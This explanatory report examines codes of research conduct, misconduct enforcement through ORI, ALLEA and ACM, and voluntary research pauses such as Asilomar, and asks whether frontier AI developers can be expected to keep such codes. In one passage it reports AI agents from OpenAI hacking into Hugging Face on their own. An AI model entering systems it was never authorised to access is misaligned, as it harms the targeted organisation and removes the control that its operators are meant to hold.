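# Codes of research conduct and whether AI developers can be expected to keep them

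## What a code of conduct is, and what it means to expect someone to keep it

A code of conduct is a written set of rules that a community, profession or company says its members must follow. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists all have such codes. Several of the best-known ones came out of scandals. The Nuremberg Code on medical experiments followed the trials of Nazi doctors, and American research ethics changed a great deal after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated and never obtained their informed consent. In 2016, a University of Oxford research project traced the need for professional codes to an imbalance of power, since professionals have expertise that their clients and the public lack. Patients and commuters can't check beforehand whether a drug will kill them or a bridge will collapse. So the profession promises to be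 competent and honest and to avoid doing harm, and in return the public trusts it.

Companies that build artificial intelligence now do research at the forefront of a science, which raises the question of whether codes like these could govern them. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of his company SpaceX. Microsoft also builds models, Nvidia sells the chips that most developers train on, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are not far behind the Americans.

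### Five kinds of rule

The phrase "code of conduct" is a poor guide to what a document does. Microsoft has at least three. Its *Trust Code* sets standards of business conduct for its staff, and a separate code for its business AI services sets requirements for customers. In September 2026, Microsoft also released a 37-page draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct", which is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described the draft as a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

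A code of research conduct covers how people do and report science. The example here is *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023) from ALLEA, a federation of Europe's academies of sciences and humanities. A professional code covers an occupation, as the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a membership society, does for computing (ACM, 2018). A company policy is a firm's own rulebook, such as the *Trust Code*. For each of these, it helps to ask who writes the rules, whom they bind, who would detect a breach and who can punish one.

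A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required a company to make. Six companies made one at the White House on 29 September 2026, in an accord that President Trump also signed (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A law, by contrast, applies whether or not anyone agreed to it. European researchers who handle personal data, for instance, must obey the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

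| Kind of rule | Example | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who detects a breach | Who can punish one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of research conduct | European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity | ALLEA | Researchers and research institutions | Colleagues, whistle-blowers, the institution | Mostly employers and funders, under national or institutional rules |
| Professional code | ACM code of ethics | ACM | ACM members | Whoever files a complaint, or ACM's ethics chair | ACM, up to expulsion |
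| Company policy | Microsoft's *Trust Code* | Microsoft | Its staff | Microsoft | Microsoft, as employer |
| Voluntary commitment | White House accord | The companies, with the White House | The six signers, by their word only | Auditors whom the signers hire, and board committees | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| Law | GDPR | The EU's legislature | Organisations that handle personal data within its scope | National data protection authorities | The same authorities and the courts |

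The kinds differ most in the last column. ALLEA wrote its code for "publicly funded and private research", so it covers company laboratories. But ALLEA has no tribunal and leaves breaches to national and institutional rules, which differ. Much of the code's force comes from EU funding, because the European Commission, as ALLEA notes, recognises it as the primary integrity standard for all EU-funded research projects. A university with EU grants therefore has a much stronger reason to take the code seriously than a company that pays for its own experiments.

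ACM has a formal procedure for enforcing its code. A complainant normally has 180 days from the alleged violation to write to the society. If the chair of ACM's ethics committee decides to pursue the complaint, an inquiry follows. A contested case can go to a hearing before the society's council, where three-quarters of all council members must agree before any penalty takes effect. The penalties range from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM, to expulsion. These may be a serious threat to an academic whose career depends on those conferences. But the procedure applies only to members, and someone ACM expels can still write software, whereas a doctor who loses a licence can no longer practise medicine.

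With a company policy, the same organisation writes the rule, looks for breaches, decides what to do about them and can change the rule. Such policies have some value, since firms do dismiss people for breaking them, but they bind the employee much more tightly than the employer.

The White House accord's full title, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*, is "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the last two words being Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to put internal controls in place, have an independent auditor assess them and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. On 3 December the companies' leaders and the administration's AI task force added deadlines to the accord, which a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*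 (2026) still called "nonbinding". The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines make a breach easier to see, but they don't change the accord's entry in the last column of the table. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that its steps could become law "over time", which would turn a voluntary commitment into a different kind of rule.

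### Honesty and restraint

Codes for researchers cover honesty in doing and reporting research. They also cover a quite different matter, restraint about research that could harm people outside the laboratory.

Honesty is the older and better-defined part. Research misconduct means knowingly or recklessly fabricating data, falsifying data or methods, or plagiarising, and scientific institutions have procedures for investigating it. ALLEA defines each act in a sentence. Fabrication, for example, is making up results and recording them as if they were real. ACM also treats fabricating data, falsifying data and making deliberately misleading claims as violations. It wants computing professionals to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties".

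The codes use softer language about restraint. Under the heading "Safeguards", ALLEA expects researchers to "recognise and weigh potential harms and risks" of their work and its applications, and to mitigate the bad effects. A researcher could weigh the harms, decide that they are acceptable and carry on without breaking that rule. ACM goes further. Its members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems, and should not deploy a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict unless they reassess it often. ACM adds that the best option "may" be not to build the system at all where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, but that wording does not require members to abandon it.

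Codes are softer on restraint than on fabrication because restraint is harder to write down as a rule and harder to enforce. An investigator can detect a fabricated result by checking whether the data exist. But a failure of restraint is a bad judgement about something that has not happened yet, and competent people will disagree about it in good faith.

Honesty and restraint are separate duties, and neither implies the other. A scientist can accurately report every step of a dangerous experiment, and a company can hold back a dangerous model while misleading the public about why. On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI showed restraint by halting the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that pacing progress "sometimes" means not training a model. But a good record on restraint is weak evidence that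 a company is honest, such as by describing its test results fully and fairly, and vice versa. The duties can also conflict, since a complete account of how a model helps with a cyberattack is useful to attackers. ALLEA acknowledges this conflict in its formula for research data, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", but the formula doesn't resolve it.

### Two senses of "expect"

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that the commitments in the White House accord were voluntary. "It sets forth expectations," he said. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quoted both men in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* and noted that enforcement remained unclear. Johnson may have meant that the companies ought to keep the commitments they signed, but a listener could easily have thought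 he was predicting that they would.

The philosopher Basu distinguishes two meanings of "expect" in *The Ethics of Expectations*. A teacher can expect students to do the reading before class without believing that they will, and plan the lesson accordingly. This expectation is normative, about what the students should do. Expecting rain tomorrow is a prediction, so it makes no sense to expect rain without believing that it will rain.

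Basu also borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper fills a cart from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. If the cart doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made one and must correct the list. A prediction that an AI company will keep its code is like the detective's list, so if the company breaks the code, the forecaster was wrong and should revise the prediction. A demand that the company keep its code is like the shopper's list, and it still stands after the breach.

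Basu points out that real expectations often mix the two. Some also involve reliance, and people who counted on someone can feel let down in a way that a mistaken weather forecaster does not. A government that holds off on legislation because it has a signed pledge is relying on the signers in this way, so it needs to be right that they will keep the pledge.

In this report, asking whether AI developers *can be expected* to keep a code mainly means asking how likely they are to keep it, given their incentives, their record and who is able to punish them. Someone can think they are unlikely to keep it and still believe that they ought to.

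The normative sense of "expect" matters for deciding whom one may fairly blame. Making a promise affects whether someone can be blamed, and philosophers disagree about why. Liberman (2020) sorts some of the main answers. David Hume held that people have reason to keep promises because breaking them damages their reputation. John Rawls thought that promise-breakers free-ride on a valuable social practice, and T. M. Scanlon thought that they violate expectations they themselves raised in someone else. Hume's answer is the most useful for prediction, but it works only if the breach becomes known and somebody whose opinion matters to the company cares about it. The other two help explain why a company that signs a pledge and then drops it can be criticized in a way that a company that never signed cannot.

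The two senses of "expect" affect each other. It seems fair to blame someone only if we could reasonably have asked them to do better, and what most people would do in their position is some guide to that. Suppose that almost any company would break a given rule once a rival had taken enough of its customers. That is a reason to predict the breach, and it may also be a reason to blame the company somewhat less and put more of the blame on whoever left it in that position. The excuse is limited, because a company that could foresee breaking the rule was free not to promise to keep it.

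### Scientists, engineers and employees at once

AI developers are hard to place in the table because their staff do several jobs at once. For example, a researcher at an AI company might test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test produces a scientific finding, so the standards of honest reporting apply to it. It is also a safety test on a product, which is engineering. And the researcher works for a business with competitors and a launch date.

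If the result is alarming, those roles conflict. A scientist would want to report the finding and an engineer to hold the product back, while the employer may want the finding kept confidential until after the launch. Under ACM's guidance, members should report signs of risk, and if leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. But ACM cannot reinstate a member who is fired for doing so. In a university, the employer, the funder and the journal are usually separate organisations, and any of them can act against a researcher who breaks the rules. In an AI company, the same organisation employs the researcher, funds the work and decides whether to publish it.

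AI researchers also do not belong to a single profession. In *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022), the environmental scientist Valerie Pasquarella pointed out that they can work without a licence, unlike doctors, and may never meet the people their work affects most. They come from computer science, medicine, finance, agriculture, the military and other fields, and the Oxford project noted that they may have no links to an accredited professional body. The computer scientist Daniel Roy told D'Agostino that the comparison with medicine was "too impoverished" to guide the field.

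The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma traces the problem mainly to engineers' role as employees. In *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) argues that AI engineers work at the behest of companies pursuing profit, and either do not know how to build better systems or have orders not to. She would make AI engineering a licensed profession. In *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, she told Gosier (2026) that this would give engineers a loyalty to something outside the firm and let them dissent from an order without having to resign. Her diagnosis is persuasive for engineers, but it fits less well with the largest decisions, such as whether to train a model at all or when to release it, because executives make those and a licence for engineers would constrain them only indirectly.

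The Oxford project observed that codes of ethics cover the behaviour of professionals and the effects of their products, on the assumption that the professionals control the products. That assumption is weaker for autonomous AI systems. In the summer of 2026, as Gosier recounts, AI agents from OpenAI hacked into the technology company Hugging Face on their own. ACM's rule against entering other people's computer systems without authorisation is written for people, and it fits badly when no person chose the target. ACM's rule about unpredictable systems fits better, because it puts the duty on the people who decided to run the agents, at the time they decided.

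## How scientific communities enforce honest research

Employers, funders and journals share the job of policing scientists, and the United States also has a government office that checks how the employer handled a case. The American rules are unusually detailed, so they are a useful example of how enforcement works.

### A misconduct case, step by step

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates misconduct in research that its health agencies support, and the largest funder among them is the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The current version of the regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, is HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). It took effect on 1 January 2025, but institutions have to follow it only for allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. Allegations received before then fall under the 2005 version unless the institution and the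 accused researcher both choose the new one in writing.

The rule applies to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism at any stage, from proposing research to reporting or reviewing it. Falsification includes leaving out data so that the record misrepresents the research. Honest error, differences of opinion and authorship disputes do not count. For a finding of misconduct, the researcher must have departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), which is much lower than in a criminal trial. The institution bears the burden of proof, but knowingly destroying records after hearing of the allegation counts as evidence of misconduct. The rule generally covers misconduct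 from the past six years, or earlier if the researcher has since reused or cited the suspect work.

A case begins when someone tells the university or HHS about possible misconduct. The university's research integrity officer first checks whether the allegation fits the definition, concerns research the rule covers and is specific enough to lead to evidence. If it does, the university must secure the research records, ideally before the accused researcher learns of the allegation, and open an inquiry.

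The inquiry normally takes no more than 90 days. The university decides only whether the allegation may have substance, and cannot find misconduct at this stage. If it may, the university must notify the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the part of HHS that oversees these cases, and begin a full investigation within 30 days. The investigators must interview the accused, the complainant and other available witnesses, and transcribe every interview. The accused can see the draft report and the evidence behind it, and has 30 days to comment. The university must complete the investigation, including the comment period, within 180 days unless ORI grants an extension.

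A designated official, who cannot be the integrity officer, then decides whether misconduct occurred and what the university will do about it. The university sends the file to ORI, which checks whether the university was thorough, competent and fair, and can add its own analysis. ORI can close the case without a separate finding, settle it, or send the researcher a charge letter with its findings and proposed penalties. The researcher has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. Under the new rule, the judge considers only whether ORI's conclusions are reasonable and free of material errors of law or fact.

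HHS can order the correction or retraction of papers, require supervision of the researcher's publicly funded work, bar the researcher from advising its agencies and try to recover the grant money. Separate regulations cover debarment, which cuts someone off from funding by any federal agency. Most penalties are fairly mild. According to an analysis cited by Retraction Watch (2026), a news site that tracks retractions and misconduct, the penalty in 65% of cases is three years of supervision or a three-year funding ban. For example, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found that a former University of Oklahoma cancer researcher had falsified data in two grant applications. ORI reports that he did not contest the finding within the 30 days allowed and received three years of supervision. But he had worked at a private biologics company since 2021, according to Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI’s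 first finding of 2026* (2026), so supervision of his publicly funded research may affect him very little.

### From a pasted image to a 15-year ban

In May 2009 Abhinav Tiwari, a graduate student at Rice University, was revising a manuscript on cancer drugs with Ariel Fernández, a chemist who held an endowed chair there. Tiwari noticed that one image in a figure covered another. He moved it and found that the image underneath did not support the paper's hypothesis. Fernández assured him that the results were legitimate and told him to submit the manuscript. Tiwari checked the other figures, found images copied from other authors' articles about unrelated experiments, and went to the university's leaders. This account comes from the judge's later summary of the case, as Retraction Watch reports it.

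A Rice panel investigated and found "repeated, deliberate acts of research misconduct". ORI received the panel's 92-page report on 30 June 2010. Fernández denied everything. He said that Tiwari had fabricated information and colluded with the university to frame him, and a former undergraduate on his team testified that the experimental work had been Tiwari's job. In the settlement that followed, Rice paid Fernández $240,000, waived its claims against him and agreed to issue no formal findings, and he agreed to leave in 2011. The settlement ended Rice's dispute with him, but ORI already had the report and was still free to act.

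The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) took another twelve years to do so. Its charge letter of November 2022 covered 12 published papers, four unpublished manuscripts, a presentation and three grant applications. Fernández appealed, and in May 2025 an administrative law judge ruled against him without an oral hearing, finding that the material facts were undisputed. His debarment began on 25 March 2026 and, according to Chemistry World's *Physical chemist receives 15-year US federal research funding ban*, lasts until late March 2041. ORI lists 11 papers that need correction or retraction, the oldest from 2005. It handled the whole case under the 2005 rule because the allegation was so old.

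Fernández says that ORI revived a dormant case to punish him for a 2021 paper arguing that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a laboratory. As evidence, he produced an email in which an NIH researcher appeared to threaten this. NIH told Retraction Watch that it had no record of the email and believed it was not authentic. A Chicago professor who had written papers with Fernández called ORI's analysis faulty. ORI's long silence does look odd, though other cases have also taken years. In December 2025 a federal court upheld a three-year debarment that had followed a ten-year investigation. Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction* covers that case and others.

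A student found the problem by moving a picture, the employer confirmed it in about a year, and the federal ban came almost sixteen years after that. By then Fernández had long since left Rice, and he told Retraction Watch, in coarser words, that nobody cared.

### Europe leaves the case with the institution

ALLEA's code has no enforcement body like ORI. Under the code, institutions should investigate fairly and without undue delay, presume the accused innocent, protect whistle-blowers and see cases through to a conclusion, but it sets no deadlines or standard of proof. Countries fill these gaps differently. Denmark and Sweden have national boards that decide serious cases themselves, while the Dutch national body only advises and the university makes the final decision.

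The European code also lists unacceptable practices besides misconduct itself, including withholding results without justification, hiding the use of AI tools, and letting a funder or sponsor compromise the independence of research or the unbiased reporting of its results. The last of these would apply to a company scientist whose manager wants an awkward result left out. But the code relies on the scientist's institution to hear the complaint, which in this case would be the company itself.

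In practice, the American system relies on institutions almost as heavily. The Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 127 cases that ORI closed that year after an institution had finished investigating. In 43 of them, the institution had found no misconduct and ORI agreed. In the other 84, the institution had found misconduct. ORI made its own finding in only two of these and declined to pursue the other 82, either because a separate federal finding was not warranted or because the institution's own measures were enough. ORI left any punishment in those 82 cases to the institutions.

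Two findings is low even for ORI. It usually makes about ten a year, and the 2025 total was the lowest since at least 2006, according to Retraction Watch. The National Science Foundation, which funds most other kinds of basic research, has an inspector general's office that handles misconduct. In early 2025, most or all of that office's research investigators were leaving.

An employer has mixed motives in these cases, because it wants to protect its reputation and the accused may be a prominent researcher who brings in a lot of grant money. Universities still investigate, largely because HHS agencies can release research funds only to institutions with an active "assurance" on file, a yearly undertaking that they have a misconduct procedure and follow it. ORI reviewed more than 6,000 assurances in 2025, and can revoke an institution's assurance for substantial or repeated failures. HHS estimated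 that the new rule would require roughly 960 hours of work a year from each of about 230 institutions.

### Journals, outside checkers and ethics boards

A journal can retract a paper by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Journals cannot seize laboratory notebooks or make anyone testify, so they often wait for the researcher's employer to investigate. In October 2026, journals retracted four studies of the neural tube, the embryo's early nervous system, after the University of Maryland found duplicated images and other problems (The Transmitter, *University probe leads to retraction of four neural tube studies*, 2026). The same month, a journal retracted a 2014 space physics paper after a University of Sydney investigation concluded that several of its figures were "likely fabricated" (Retraction Watch, *Another Sydney investigation of astrophysicist leads to retraction*,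 2026).

When journals start examining a researcher's work, they may find many problems. Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026) reports that Eliezer Masliah, formerly a top neuroscientist at NIH, has 32 retractions, 15 of them from 2026. Journals can also hold companies accountable, but only if the companies publish. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a biotech company's paper on Parkinson's disease among the week's retractions, for data manipulation.

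Peer reviewers rarely catch fabrication, because they usually see the manuscript but not the raw data. Readers catch more of it after publication. In March 2026, ORI sanctioned a former postdoctoral researcher at Mount Sinai in New York for falsifying images. The scientist Paul Brookes read about the case and ran the researcher's papers through an AI tool that spots duplicate images. He found that a 2019 paper in *Science Signaling* contained an image identical to one in an earlier study, and four months after the sanction the journal was retracting it. Brookes had no official role in the case and worked from published papers, so the retraction depended on the journal's willingness to act on what he found.

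Ethics boards, by contrast, act before the research starts. In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule requires federally funded research on people to have the approval of an institutional review board. The board checks that participants give informed consent and that the risks to them are reasonable, and it can stop a study that breaks the board's conditions. A scientist who skips this review can lose the funding, and many journals will refuse the paper.

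The boards' legal reach has two limits that matter for technology companies. The first is that the Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company experimenting on its own users at its own expense generally falls outside it. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether seeing more positive or negative posts would change the emotional tone of their own. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, decided that its board did not need to review an experiment that Facebook had run for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal, *PNAS*, published an expression of concern about consent but acknowledged that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.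 The paper has not been retracted. Some laws also cover private research. Maryland applies the federal standard to all research on people in the state, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires board review for most clinical trials of drugs, whoever pays for them. The FDA can require this because drugmakers need its permission to sell their drugs.

The other limit is that the boards protect only the people who take part in a study. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so a board could properly approve an experiment that is safe for its volunteers but dangerous for everyone else. Scientists have handled such dangers in other ways, including by agreeing to pause whole lines of work.

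### How much misconduct gets through

Surveys are the main evidence on how common misconduct is. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.5%). The 2% figure is probably too low, because some people won't confess even in an anonymous survey. When surveys asked about colleagues, about 14% of respondents knew of falsification. This doesn't measure the share of scientists who cheat, since several people may know about the same offender.

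In *Prevalence of Research Misconduct and Questionable Research Practices*, Xie, Wang and Kong (2021) updated Fanelli's analysis and found that 2.9% of researchers admitted to misconduct and 15.5% had seen it in others. Their definition included plagiarism, which Fanelli had left out, so the higher numbers are not good evidence that scientists have become less honest.

The Dutch national survey gave a higher estimate. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna et al., 2022) analysed answers from 6,813 academics about the previous three years. For the most sensitive questions it used a randomised technique, in which chance partly determines the answer, so no individual reply shows that someone committed misconduct. It estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified it. About half said they frequently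 engaged in at least one questionable practice, a much wider category that includes inadequate record-keeping. Only about a fifth of the academics invited took part, and careless answers can inflate estimates from the randomised technique, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

The Dutch survey also found that academics who thought reviewers were likely to detect fabricated data had lower odds of reporting that they had committed misconduct, as did those who subscribed more strongly to the norms of science. These are correlations, and the first may arise because people who cheat successfully learn that detection is unlikely. Still, both fit the idea that conscience and the fear of getting caught keep researchers honest.

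Most offenders probably never face an official finding. NIH says its grants support more than 300,000 researchers. If 2% of them fabricate or falsify data at some point, that is about 6,000 people, while ORI makes about ten findings in a normal year. Employers catch more, but nobody publishes a full count of the cases.

When journals do catch someone, the damage spreads beyond the retracted paper. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin, Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier papers of scientists who had a retraction with closely matched papers by others. Citations to the earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year, but there was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. This gives scientists a good reason to admit mistakes, although those who report themselves have mostly made honest ones. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found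 a drop of about 10%. Eminent scientists suffered more than obscure ones, but only when the cause was misconduct, so they have more to lose by cheating.

These penalties work best against individuals with a reputation to lose, and less well against paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers or places on the author list. A mill has no scientific career to protect, and it can move to another journal when one shuts it out. Richardson, Hong, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years. Retractions were doubling only every 3.3 years, so journals were falling further behind.

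Governments can still punish the customers of paper mills. *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026), on the Chinese science news site 科学网, lists 12 paper-mill cases that China's National Health Commission published on 5 November 2026, its sixth such batch. In one, a hospital researcher had used a mill to submit a paper with fabricated and altered data. His employer barred him from publicly funded research for ten years and from promotion for five, and his name went into a national database of serious offenders. Another author received a five-year funding ban for buying data for a paper that was never published. Enforcers can therefore punish fraud in unpublished work, but these authors worked at hospitals that answer to the health authorities, and their careers depended on public grants and promotions.

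### When the research is private and unpublished

Each of these enforcers has power over scientists because they need a grant, a job or space in a journal from it. It has less power over people who no longer need these things. For example, ORI barred a former laboratory technician at Washington State University from federally funded research for three years, but he had left science years earlier.

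The American misconduct rule also applies to industrial laboratories if they apply for or receive HHS support for biomedical or behavioural research. HHS then counts them as "institutions" with the same duties as a university. A company that pays for its own research has none of these duties. It can discipline a scientist who fakes results, and it often has good reason to, since bad data lead to bad products. But when a fake or missing result suits the company, it has no funder to answer to and may prefer not to investigate.

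Publication brings back some of the outside checks. A company that wants the prestige of a good journal has to accept its rules and the risk of retraction. If the company posts a report on its own website instead, outsiders can still criticise it, but no editor can retract it. If the company doesn't publish at all, people like Brookes can't examine its research.

The remaining checks are mostly the company's own staff, outsiders who can test the finished product, and general laws against deception. The blood-testing company Theranos shows how these can work. It published almost nothing about its technology while telling investors and patients that it could run many tests on a few drops of blood. Employees went to regulators and to a journalist at *The Wall Street Journal*, and inspectors found serious problems in its laboratory. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding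 investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Fraud convictions can bring much harsher penalties than ORI can impose, including prison, but prosecutors have to prove that someone lied to get money or property. A company that finds an alarming result, tells nobody and makes no false claim about it may not have committed fraud.

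## When scientists agree to hold back dangerous research

Misconduct procedures deal with people who pretend to have done good work, whereas a scientist tempted to break a pause wants to do real work and to do it first. Unlike a fabricated result, which is worthless once exposed, a forbidden experiment that succeeds is still a discovery. The usual rewards of science therefore favour whoever breaks the agreement, while those who keep it lose time and perhaps lose the discovery to someone else.

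Biologists have still managed to hold back together, most famously over recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms.

### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut out a piece of DNA, attach it to a small ring of bacterial DNA and let a bacterium copy the result. The bacterium they used most was *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. Some biologists at a 1973 conference worried that a modified strain could escape and spread disease, and they asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it.

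The academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already shelved his own plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work.

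The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them, and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach became known. The pause also lasted only about seven months.

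The voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research ended at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. NIH's cancer institute and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting. On the last day the participants went through a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with proper containment.

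The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched four levels of containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. The highest level required air locks, showers on the way out and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

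### How grants turned an agreement into a rule

The Asilomar agreement had no means of enforcement, and its influence soon weakened. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Some towns were also threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. Fredrickson was so keen to issue rules that he released them before finishing the environmental review that federal law seemed to require.

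NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they applied from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). They weren't law, but NIH paid for most of the affected research and could make compliance a condition of funding. Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply the same rules to the research they funded.

Scientists who broke the rules on recombinant DNA could lose their funding. In 1980, Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the approval he needed at home. He lost several federal grants and had to resign as head of his division.

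The rules also became much easier to keep. Johnson (1982) reported in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that many people had come to believe the early risk estimates were exaggerated. NIH lowered its containment requirements twice in 1980, and in 1981 it exempted work with the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-wrote a proposal that year to make the guidelines voluntary and drop all penalties. In 1982, NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

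### The companies that NIH could not reach

Herbert Boyer, another signer of the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA, several of which would have covered private laboratories. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none became law.

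The government instead offered to process companies' patent applications faster if they certified that they were following the guidelines. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a guide to the scheme, conceded that the government had no legal power to make private institutions comply. Some local governments went further and passed ordinances. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

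Most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson. That is encouraging, but they had good reasons besides conscience. Congress might have passed a harsher law, a company that ignored the rules would have been in serious trouble after an accident, and the rules loosened every year. Nobody tested whether companies would have kept a strict rule that stopped them from selling a profitable product for a decade.

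### He Jiankui and the embryo-editing companies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They could not stop anyone who went ahead.

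In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene *CCR5* to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third edited child was born the following year. Chinese investigators found that He had raised his own money, evaded oversight and forged an ethics approval. He had told several American scientists about the project beforehand. Some advised him against it, but none stopped him or made the project public.

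He seems to have expected fame, but he met almost universal condemnation. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The charge was a general one because Chinese guidance at the time prohibited implanting edited embryos but set no criminal penalty. China made such implantation a specific crime in 2021.

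In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, eggs or sperm. It would last for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself under agreed conditions. Governments never adopted a global moratorium, although around 70 countries prohibit the practice in their own laws or rules. In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

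In 2025, however, at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman. Both companies said they would study safety before attempting a pregnancy, so they had not broken the norm that He Jiankui broke, but they had a commercial reason to want it abandoned.

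The United States has relied on two restrictions on research with human embryos. Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which makes such a trial illegal. An older provision bars federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. A side effect of the older provision is that NIH has no grants for this research that it could threaten to withdraw.

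### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the usual estimate is that it would take another 10 to 30 years.

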